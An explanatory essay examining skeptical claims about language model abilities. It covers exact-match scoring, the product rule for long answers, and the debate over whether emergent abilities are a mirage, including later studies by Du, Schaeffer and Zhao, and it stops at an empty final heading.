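# Skeptical findings about language model reasoning that went further than their evidence

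## How a skeptical result can claim too much

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how well language models solve logic puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. One puzzle asks for a way to bring pairs of people across a river in a small boat. Lawsen (2025) pointed out the same month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the scoring program marked the models as failing. The mistake affects only one of the four puzzles, so it does not necessarily invalidate the study, but it raises the question of how much a failed test shows about what a model can do.

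A deflationary critique is a study or argument holding that a model's apparent ability is absent, weaker than claimed, or a product of how it was measured. Researchers need such work because impressive scores have often misled them. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a simple program that added distracting text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The added text did not fool people, but the best system in the study, which scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test, scored 39 and 50 on two altered versions. Newer systems still need this kind of checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes an "evaluation gap": many common tests are out of date, cover a narrow set of tasks, or contain questions that were in the models' training data, so a high score may be a poor guide to practical use.

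In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) collected cases in which researchers made current systems look less capable than they were, often in reaction to hype. He argues that this does harm. A company that sees a system working well for its purposes has little reason to trust researchers who call the system incapable, and it may ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased. He also argues that society prepares badly for abilities that experts have said do not exist. Bowman reasons from incentives and has no data on how companies respond, but the mechanism is plausible.

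### Models, tokens and scoring

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A standard model answers without a long trained reasoning phase. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good outputs, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. Some papers call reasoning models "large reasoning models", or LRMs.

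The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean after somewhat muddled reasoning.

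A single model can reason before answering some requests and not others. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for software developers, describes models that determine for each request whether to reason first and for how long, with an "effort" setting that makes them more or less likely to do so. A test report that names the model but omits the setting therefore leaves out something that can change the result.

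Thinking tokens are the units of text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, the company's models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them for one problem. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens are thinking. The token budget, which is the largest number of tokens a model may write in one response, covers both the thinking and the answer. Some developers have also set a smaller cap on the thinking alone, as Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation did in 2025. If the thinking uses up the whole budget, the response stops, possibly before the answer begins. For this reason, OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens. A scoring program that checks only final answers cannot distinguish a response that ran out of tokens from one that went wrong.

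Results also depend heavily on how the scorer treats an answer that is nearly right. Under exact-match scoring, one wrong element makes the whole answer wrong, so a 255-move solution with an illegal 200th move gets the same zero as a blank page. There is a good case for this strictness, since a plan with an illegal move does not work. But the score does not measure how close the model came, and it is easy to misread on long answers.

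### The product rule

Suppose an answer consists of L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

P(all L steps right) = p × p × … × p = p^L

One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. The percentages below come from the formula alone and don't describe any actual model.

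| Disks | Steps (L) | Success at p = 0.99 | Success at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the column for p = 0.99, the model's error rate is one step in a hundred at every number of disks. It usually succeeds at five disks and nearly always fails at eight only because the answer gets longer. On a plot of success against the number of disks, that drop would look as though the model had reached the limit of its ability.

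An ability can seem to appear just as abruptly. If the task stays at 31 steps and the accuracy of each step, p, rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then to 0.99, the success rate rises from 4% to 20% and then to 73%. A researcher who recorded only whole answers would see the model go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, while the accuracy of each step rose by nine percentage points.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to a chosen level s. The answer is about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy on each step. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so a tenfold cut in errors allows a task ten times as long. On the Tower of Hanoi, the same improvement adds three disks, from six to nine. The improvement can therefore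 look great or trivial depending on whether the researcher plots steps or disks.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. *Faith and Fate* (2023) uses it to argue that transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, may be too limited for problems that combine many steps. Sinha and colleagues use it to argue that small gains in accuracy per step are worth pursuing, because they let a model complete much longer tasks. Both conclusions follow from the formula, which can't be used to predict how high p will go.

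The formula also rests on two assumptions, and real models may break both. One is that a mistake is final. *Faith and Fate* relaxes this a little. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, c the largest chance of getting back from a wrong intermediate result to the right one, and s_n the probability of being right after n steps. Then

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s_(n−1) + c

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches c/(c + ε). If recovery is a hundred times rarer than error, this ceiling is about 1%, and the pessimistic conclusion stands. If the two are equally likely, the ceiling is 50%, however long the task is. The paper assumes c is far smaller than ε because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right one by luck. That is reasonable for a system that never revisits its earlier steps, but a reasoning model can rework a step in its thinking before it commits to a final answer, so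 it can also recover by correcting the error.

The product rule's other assumption is that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues found that error rates rise as a task goes on, partly because models without a thinking phase become more likely to err once their own earlier mistakes are in the text before them. Clustered errors can greatly change the overall success rate. If half of a model's attempts are flawless and the other half have a step accuracy of 0.98, the average step accuracy is 0.99, for which the product rule predicts 8% success over 255 steps. The true figure would be about 50%. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", meaning a baseline to compare results with. The rule shows that whole-answer scores can collapse while accuracy per step stays the same, but finding out whether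 that happened in a given experiment requires examining the steps.

### Three questions for critiques and replies

A critique overreaches when its evidence doesn't support its conclusion about the measurement, the cause of a failure, or the range of models and years covered. A reply can overreach in the same ways. For example, the first version of Lawsen's comment had an error in its token arithmetic, which a later version corrects.

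A skeptical result depends on a sound measurement. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity, a term from psychology, as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. For a puzzle test, this requires simple checks that each puzzle has a solution, that the instructions ask for what the scorer rewards, and that the output limit leaves room for the answer. The choice of questions also matters. Bowman discusses test sets made by collecting questions that a particular system gets wrong. That system necessarily scores zero and similar systems will also do badly, so the low scores don't show how often any of them fails on ordinary questions. A reply to a skeptical result needs the same scrutiny if it reports success on a changed version of the task, because the new version may test something easier.

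A skeptical result can claim too much when it attributes a failure to a missing capacity without ruling out other causes. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the behavior produced on a given occasion under given constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that passing or failing one test does not prove whether a model has a capacity. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives an example from work by Hu and Frank. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether it can make explicit judgments about grammar, and a model might lack that skill while still being sensitive to the grammar itself.

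This distinction between competence and performance can be abused. A defender of the models can always suppose that the competence is there and something got in its way, and then no failure would ever count against them. That supposition is supported when someone names the obstacle, removes it and finds that performance recovers. Critics likewise need to show that a failure comes from missing competence. A model that scores zero on a long puzzle may have had no workable plan, or it may have had one and made a mistake while carrying it out, and the score doesn't show which.

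A skeptical result claims too much when its conclusion is extended beyond the models tested, as happened with the SQuAD result. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on the altered tests where the best 2017 system had scored 39 and 50, which cut the error rate roughly in half. Bowman found researchers still citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Part of the problem is that research lags behind new models. In a random sample of ten papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference, he found none that examined a model released after the summer of 2019. He recommends that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it.

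Critics replying to a skeptical finding also have to consider the date of the model tested. If a 2026 model solves a puzzle that a 2024 model failed to solve, the claim that the limit was permanent is wrong, but the finding about the 2024 model may have been accurate.

These questions apply to three well-known critiques. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo asked whether the choice of metric explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* examined how well reasoning models solve puzzles as the puzzles grow. In *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* and other papers from 2022 onward, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues tested whether a language model can work out a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal.

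## The argument that emergent abilities are a mirage

In 2022, 450 researchers compiled BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks for testing language models. They found that larger models did steadily better on most tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). On other tasks, scores stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then jumped. One task was to name the film described by a row of emojis. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), the simplest models produced rambling text about "a man who is a man", models of medium complexity answered *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*.

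In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against model scale, the line stays close to the score expected from random guessing until some threshold, then climbs well above it. They measured scale by training computation and by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

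*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes two senses of "emergent." In the broader sense, everything a neural network learns to do is emergent, because its developers design only its structure and training procedure. The dispute is about the narrower sense, in which abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

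### What Wei and colleagues found

The evidence came from standard models built between 2020 and 2022. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* counts 67 BIG-bench tasks and 51 MMLU subjects. The rest are tasks from individual papers and prompting techniques that help only large models.

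One of these tasks, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one example in its prompt. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change.

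Wei and colleagues recognized that size was not the only factor. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, possibly because of better training data or differences in architecture. They also warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make gradual improvement look like a jump. For six BIG-bench tasks, they plotted cross-entropy loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, and found that it improved even among small models whose ordinary scores stayed flat. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because they also saw them on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require long answers.

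### How a smooth improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a mathematical model. It begins with the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. Researchers have repeatedly found that this loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly following a power law. For a model with N parameters,

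loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so a larger N gives a smaller loss. Reversing the logarithm gives the probability of getting a single token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

As the loss falls toward zero, p rises smoothly toward 1. A researcher who scores an answer of L tokens by exact match then sees, by the product rule,

exact match ≈ p(N)^L

An alternative is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Ignoring insertions and deletions, its expected value is

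token edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

This metric is linear in the error rate per token, so halving the error rate halves the distance. The table shows both metrics for a five-token answer, calculated from the formulas alone.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 8% | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.50 |
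| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

For a five-token answer, exact match rises by about 5 percentage points when accuracy per token goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and by about 26 points when it goes from 0.8 to 0.9. The edit distance falls by half a token in both cases.

With five-token answers, the exact-match curve looks more like a bend than a jump, but longer answers make it sharper. A small test can hide the early part of the rise, since a model with a true success rate of 3% will score zero on a 20-question test slightly more than half the time. Gaps between model sizes also make the rise look more sudden. If a developer built no models between the second row of the table and the last, the graph would go straight from 8% to 77%. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the choice of metric, too few test questions and too few large models can together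 fully explain a sharp and unpredictable rise.

Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, because the model only has to pick one option. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability on the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the grade from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct option, so the same change lowers it only from 0.30 to 0.20. Over a whole test, though, the average grade will jump only if many questions cross the halfway point at about the same model size.

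The formulas are approximations. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent and that the error rate is not constant within an answer. Only the rough shape of the curve matters for their purpose, but that shape depends on accuracy per token rising smoothly on the task in question, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Rescoring arithmetic

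The researchers first tested GPT-3 and its InstructGPT variants, because GPT-3's arithmetic was a prominent example of emergence and OpenAI let outsiders query the models. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they scored the answers by exact match, the ability to solve problems with four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size.

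They also generated more test problems so that they could measure very low success rates. Even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match. As the formulas predict, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

This is good evidence that small models' apparent inability to do arithmetic was partly due to how it was measured. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth at every size, because OpenAI offered only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, and results from four models can't show how performance changes between those sizes.

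### Where the claimed jumps occur

The second test covered many more tasks but relied mostly on published results, because developers had not released the outputs of several model families. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that emergence should appear under any reasonable metric if it comes from a model's ability at a task, but mostly under a few metrics if it comes from the choice of metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used an "emergence score" from the BIG-bench project to look for jumps in performance. The score is the gap between a model family's best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next, and it is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. A family that scores 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 as its models get larger has an emergence score of 4, while one that scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60 has an emergence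 score of 59. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's task designers preferred, at most five showed possible emergence.

A high score only suggests emergence, so the researchers also went through the tasks that Wei had labeled by hand. Here the jumps appeared under four of the 39 metrics, and two accounted for more than 92% of them:

- Multiple Choice Grade, the all-or-nothing grade for picking an option.
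- Exact String Match, BIG-bench's form of exact-match scoring.

The 92% is weaker evidence if BIG-bench uses these two metrics on most tasks, because most of the jumps would then appear under them anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores one task with several metrics, and they take the lack of jumps under the others as support for their view. More direct evidence comes from LaMDA, whose outputs were available. They took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to show emergence under Multiple Choice Grade, rescored them with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared.

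They could not do the same for PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private. That leaves out much of the original evidence, since 93 of the 118 BIG-bench tasks and MMLU subjects on Wei's list are there because of results from PaLM or Chinchilla.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations will probably show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although multiplying their figures gives 88,000, which is still large enough for the warning to hold.

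### Making emergence on purpose

In the third test, Miranda and colleagues tried to create emergent abilities in image-processing networks, which they chose because, as far as they knew, no one had seen sudden jumps in that field. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, Miranda describes this as the reverse of the language experiments, since they replaced a gentle metric with a harsh one rather than a harsh metric with a gentle one.

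One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

They got a similar effect with networks that classify handwritten digits and characters. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly as the networks got larger. When a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, the curve became sharp enough to resemble published examples of emergence, and for the characters a group of three was enough.

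These experiments show that a harsh metric can produce an apparent jump in a network that is improving gradually. Showing that a particular jump in a language model came about this way requires rescoring that model's own outputs, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for GPT-3 and LaMDA.

### What the paper claimed and what others took from it

Schaeffer and colleagues use "emergent abilities" to mean sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs on specific tasks. They do not dispute that large models can do things that small ones cannot. In the published version, the limitations section opens with a warning that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that language models cannot display emergent abilities. They say their message is that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages. They also discuss a rival theory, in which the scaling law itself has a break,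 and accept that both explanations could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to.

In a preprint earlier in the year, Schaeffer and colleagues included a similar warning but also wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". They softened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But in the caption of that version's main explanatory figure, they still attributed the emergent abilities of large language models to the researcher's chosen metrics, without the word "some". Someone who read only the title, abstract and captions could easily come away with the stronger claim.

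That claim spread widely. On 8 May 2023, ten days after the preprint appeared, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published an article titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, which turned the researchers' question into a statement. In the article, Schaeffer says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". A subheading says that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable, and the text below it tells readers not to worry about creating such a system by accident. The article does not mention that the paper does not rule out real emergent abilities.

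It also describes the results loosely. It reports that 25 of 29 metrics show "continuous, linear growth" in ability as models get larger, but the published paper counts 39 metrics and finds that most of them show no emergence. Ability can grow without sudden jumps and still not grow linearly. Token edit distance, for example, is roughly linear in the error rate per token, but not necessarily in model size.

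The experiments provide much weaker support for the claim that general intelligence will be foreseeable. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly predicted how a change of metric or a larger test would alter the results of existing models, but they did not forecast what an unbuilt model would be able to do. That would require knowing which task to watch, how quickly accuracy per token would rise, and what level of accuracy would make the ability useful or dangerous. Schaeffer's own remark in the article, that "we should be able to see it coming", goes well beyond the evidence from two arithmetic tasks and a reanalysis of BIG-bench.

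The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng drew a similar conclusion in a newsletter letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (Ng, 2024). He compares exact match to a combination lock. If a model must get ten digits right, gradual progress on each digit looks like sudden success on the whole. He infers that harmful abilities will also develop gradually and that testers will have plenty of time to notice them. But the curves in the paper are smooth with respect to model size, and the time available depends on which models developers build and how quickly. A developer who goes from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion, as OpenAI did within the GPT-3 family, skips the sizes in between, so the next model can be much more capable than the last even if the curve is smooth.

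Other coverage was more careful. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* reported the main argument and passed on the warning that language models might still have emergent abilities. It suggested that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which the paper had not examined, could be one.

In December 2023, Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) listed the paper in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* as one of two outstanding main-track papers. Quanta Magazine covered it the following February. Less than a year earlier, the magazine had told readers that large models were displaying "startling, unpredictable behaviors". Now it asked in a headline how quickly models learn unexpected skills, and stated beneath it that the abilities develop gradually and predictably, "depending on how you measure them". Koyejo told the magazine that strong claims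 of emergence had as much to do with measurement as with what the models were doing, a considerably milder claim than Schaeffer's comment to Stanford. The article also quoted several researchers who were not convinced.

*Wired* republished the article in March 2024 under a headline that simply called the abilities a mirage. Its summary described the jumps as "neither surprising nor unpredictable", as quoted in a discussion forum post by Filings (2024), *'AI' Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. Quanta had mentioned measurement as a qualification, but the summary made it the explanation for all the jumps. This short version was still in use in March 2026, when slides for a Stanford session, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), gave "no" as the paper's answer to whether emergent abilities are real.

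## What the mirage argument leaves unexplained

The Stanford slides that gave "no" as the answer ended with reasons for doubt. The ReFORM Reading Group pointed out that the argument assumes a scaling law, and that many abilities people care about may not depend smoothly on the probability of each token. The group also noted that abrupt transitions are common in mathematics. In a large random network, for example, slightly increasing the density of links can take a group of points that are all linked to each other from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present.

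Researchers have pressed similar objections since 2023, and some of the evidence for them comes from Schaeffer and Koyejo's own later work.

### When only the whole answer counts

In his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under a less strict metric. He argued that the jumps still matter because people often need the whole answer to be right. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it seems unhelpful, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. Under token edit distance, for example, 37 and 98 are equally far from 38 if each digit is one token, although 37 is off by 1 and 98 is off by 60.

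Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could reply that they were explaining the shape of the curve and never denied that correct answers are more useful than nearly correct ones. A user can see a large change even when the underlying progress is gradual. Exact match can also reject answers a user would accept, such as a correct answer in different words. Wei's objection is therefore strong for arithmetic and weaker for tasks with many acceptable answers. It also doesn't settle whether anyone could have predicted the change.

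### Predicting a threshold in advance

Wei agreed that a smoothly improving metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict scores on a harsher one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He and his co-authors had not been able to predict when ordinary scores would rise from the improving cross-entropy loss of small models.

Someone who already has the results can look for a metric that makes them smooth. A forecaster has to know beforehand how long the answers will be, how errors cluster within them, and how fast the loss will fall on that particular task. The mirage paper's own formulas show how sensitive a forecast is to the last of these. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, the number of parameters at which a model gets a share s of its L-token answers right is

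N = c × (ln(1/s) / L)^(1/α)

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 0.5 per token on a task with ten-token answers. It gets fewer than 1% of the answers right. Getting half of them right requires a loss of about 0.07, which takes about 52 billion parameters if α is −0.5 and about 140 billion if α is −0.4. The forecaster must estimate α from small models, and an error of 0.1 can nearly triple the predicted model size. The calculation also assumes that the larger model will have similar training data and methods.

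In defense of the mirage argument, edit distance and the Brier score are ordinary metrics that a researcher could choose before seeing any results. But Wei gives examples where a smoother metric would not have removed the sudden jump in performance. On a BIG-bench task that involves writing text in the phonetic alphabet, the cross-entropy loss has a large kink. He also shows that several metrics that award partial credit still rise sharply at the same model size.

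### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for such cases by training more than 30 models from scratch. They compared the models by pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the text a model first learns from, because size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because its training text was larger and better filtered.

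The researchers trained their three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each.

Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam questions in C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K's math word problems.

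Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two other ways to test whether all-or-nothing grading had caused the flat stretch. The probability of the correct option also began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't show any knowledge of the answers. Their version of the score sums the squared errors on all the options, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither can pick out correct answers better than chance. Only a score below 0.75 shows that ability, and the models did not achieve one until their loss reached the threshold.

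This criticism applies to the mirage paper, in which the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo switched to the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculated what random guessing would score on the four BIG-bench tasks in that comparison and concluded that only the largest model did better. But they had to guess how Schaeffer's team had scaled the score, so their conclusion is plausible but unconfirmed.

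They found a bend in the curve, with accuracy climbing gradually once the loss is below 2.2. This supports the claim that early results can fail to reveal later ones more than it supports the idea that abilities arrive all at once. They rescored only the two multiple-choice exams and graded the math problems by exact match, so the product rule could still explain the flat stretch in the math results.

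The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. They could not look for the threshold in two public model families, because even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released intermediate copies of LLaMA. Yet they write that they "prove the existence of emergent abilities," which is a strong claim to base on one training corpus. Their definition also makes emergence easier to find, because it counts any ability that is absent at a higher loss and present at a lower one, even if the change is gradual.

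### Probability that moves among the wrong answers

Schaeffer and Koyejo returned to the subject with a larger team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each score through the calculation that produces it:

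1. The model assigns a probability to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
2. The tester ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. The tester marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

Before the rescaling, the probability a model gives the correct option follows scale closely. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of that probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, that share fell to about 40%, and grading answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

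The rescaling does so much damage because it makes the result depend on the wrong options too. The invented numbers below show how this can happen on one question. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors on all the options.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Correct option's share | Grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1 | 0.34 |
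| Medium | 8% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 40% | 0 | 0.62 |
| Large | 16% | 10% | 3% | 3% | 50% | 1 | 0.37 |

The probability of the correct option doubles from each model to the next, a trend that a forecaster could easily extend. But the grade goes from right to wrong and back, because wrong option A briefly overtakes the correct one. The Brier score gets worse and then recovers for the same reason. Schaeffer and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model puts 40% on the correct option. Its answer is graded right if it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, and wrong if it puts all 60% on one of them.

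These shifts don't cancel out over a whole test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the grade only if one of them is probable enough to rival the correct option, and another question won't necessarily shift the opposite way. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some reason to think this is possible, since the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

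The result qualifies the 2023 paper, in which the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps. In the later study, the Brier score did not restore the relationship with scale that the rescaling had weakened. Both findings can hold, because a model family's average score can rise without a jump while scores on individual questions go up and down. The later study is limited to multiple-choice questions and measures correlations without testing forecasts. Some of the loss of correlation at the final step is unavoidable, since a grade of 0 or 1 cannot closely follow a continuous quantity, even if the grade changes only once.

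### Training runs that split into successes and failures

Published scaling curves usually show one trained model at each size. Training the same model again with a different random seed, which sets things like the starting values of its parameters, might have produced a quite different result.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. They trained the models on examples of length up to 35 and tested them on examples of length 40. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly.

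An average can be misleading when runs split like this. If 30% of runs score 90 and the rest score 0, the average is 27, which is far from any single run's score. If 60% score 90 at the next size, the average doubles to 54. A developer who trains one model at each size might see 0 followed by 90 and conclude that the ability requires the larger size, although the smaller model could have learned it with a different random seed.

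The split did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found that the possibility of success can appear abruptly. When they varied the number of layers, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, although most runs succeeded only at a larger size.

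Zhao and colleagues argue that both camps are partly wrong, because continuous metrics do not always remove the jumps, and a jump in one published curve may occur well above the smallest size that can learn the task. Wei had pointed to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then spikes, and doubted that a different metric would make them look smooth. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes in which average accuracy fell as models grew because a smaller share of training runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept rising. A dip followed by a spike could therefore come from luck in training, though Wei's examples may have other causes.

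The evidence from language models of practical size is more limited. Repeating their full training would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, reset their final layers to random values and trained them further on various mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better.

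The runs that scored near zero had failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, so this split is mostly about the test's format. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that MMLU scores jump once a model has learned that format. If so, the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU might partly mark the point at which a model learns the format. Resetting part of a finished model also differs from ordinary training, and it is unknown whether repeated runs of the largest models would split in this way.

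They also read too much into a number from the mirage paper, taking it to mean that 8% of the BIG-bench datasets with strong jumps remain emergent. The mirage paper attributed more than 92% of the jumps to two metrics. The remaining 8% appeared under other metrics, but would not necessarily survive every metric.

A single model's smooth curve can also contain abrupt jumps. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarizes a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that networks learn separate skills one at a time, starting with those that come up most often. The network learns each skill abruptly, but the combined result is steady progress.

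### Attempts to forecast emergence

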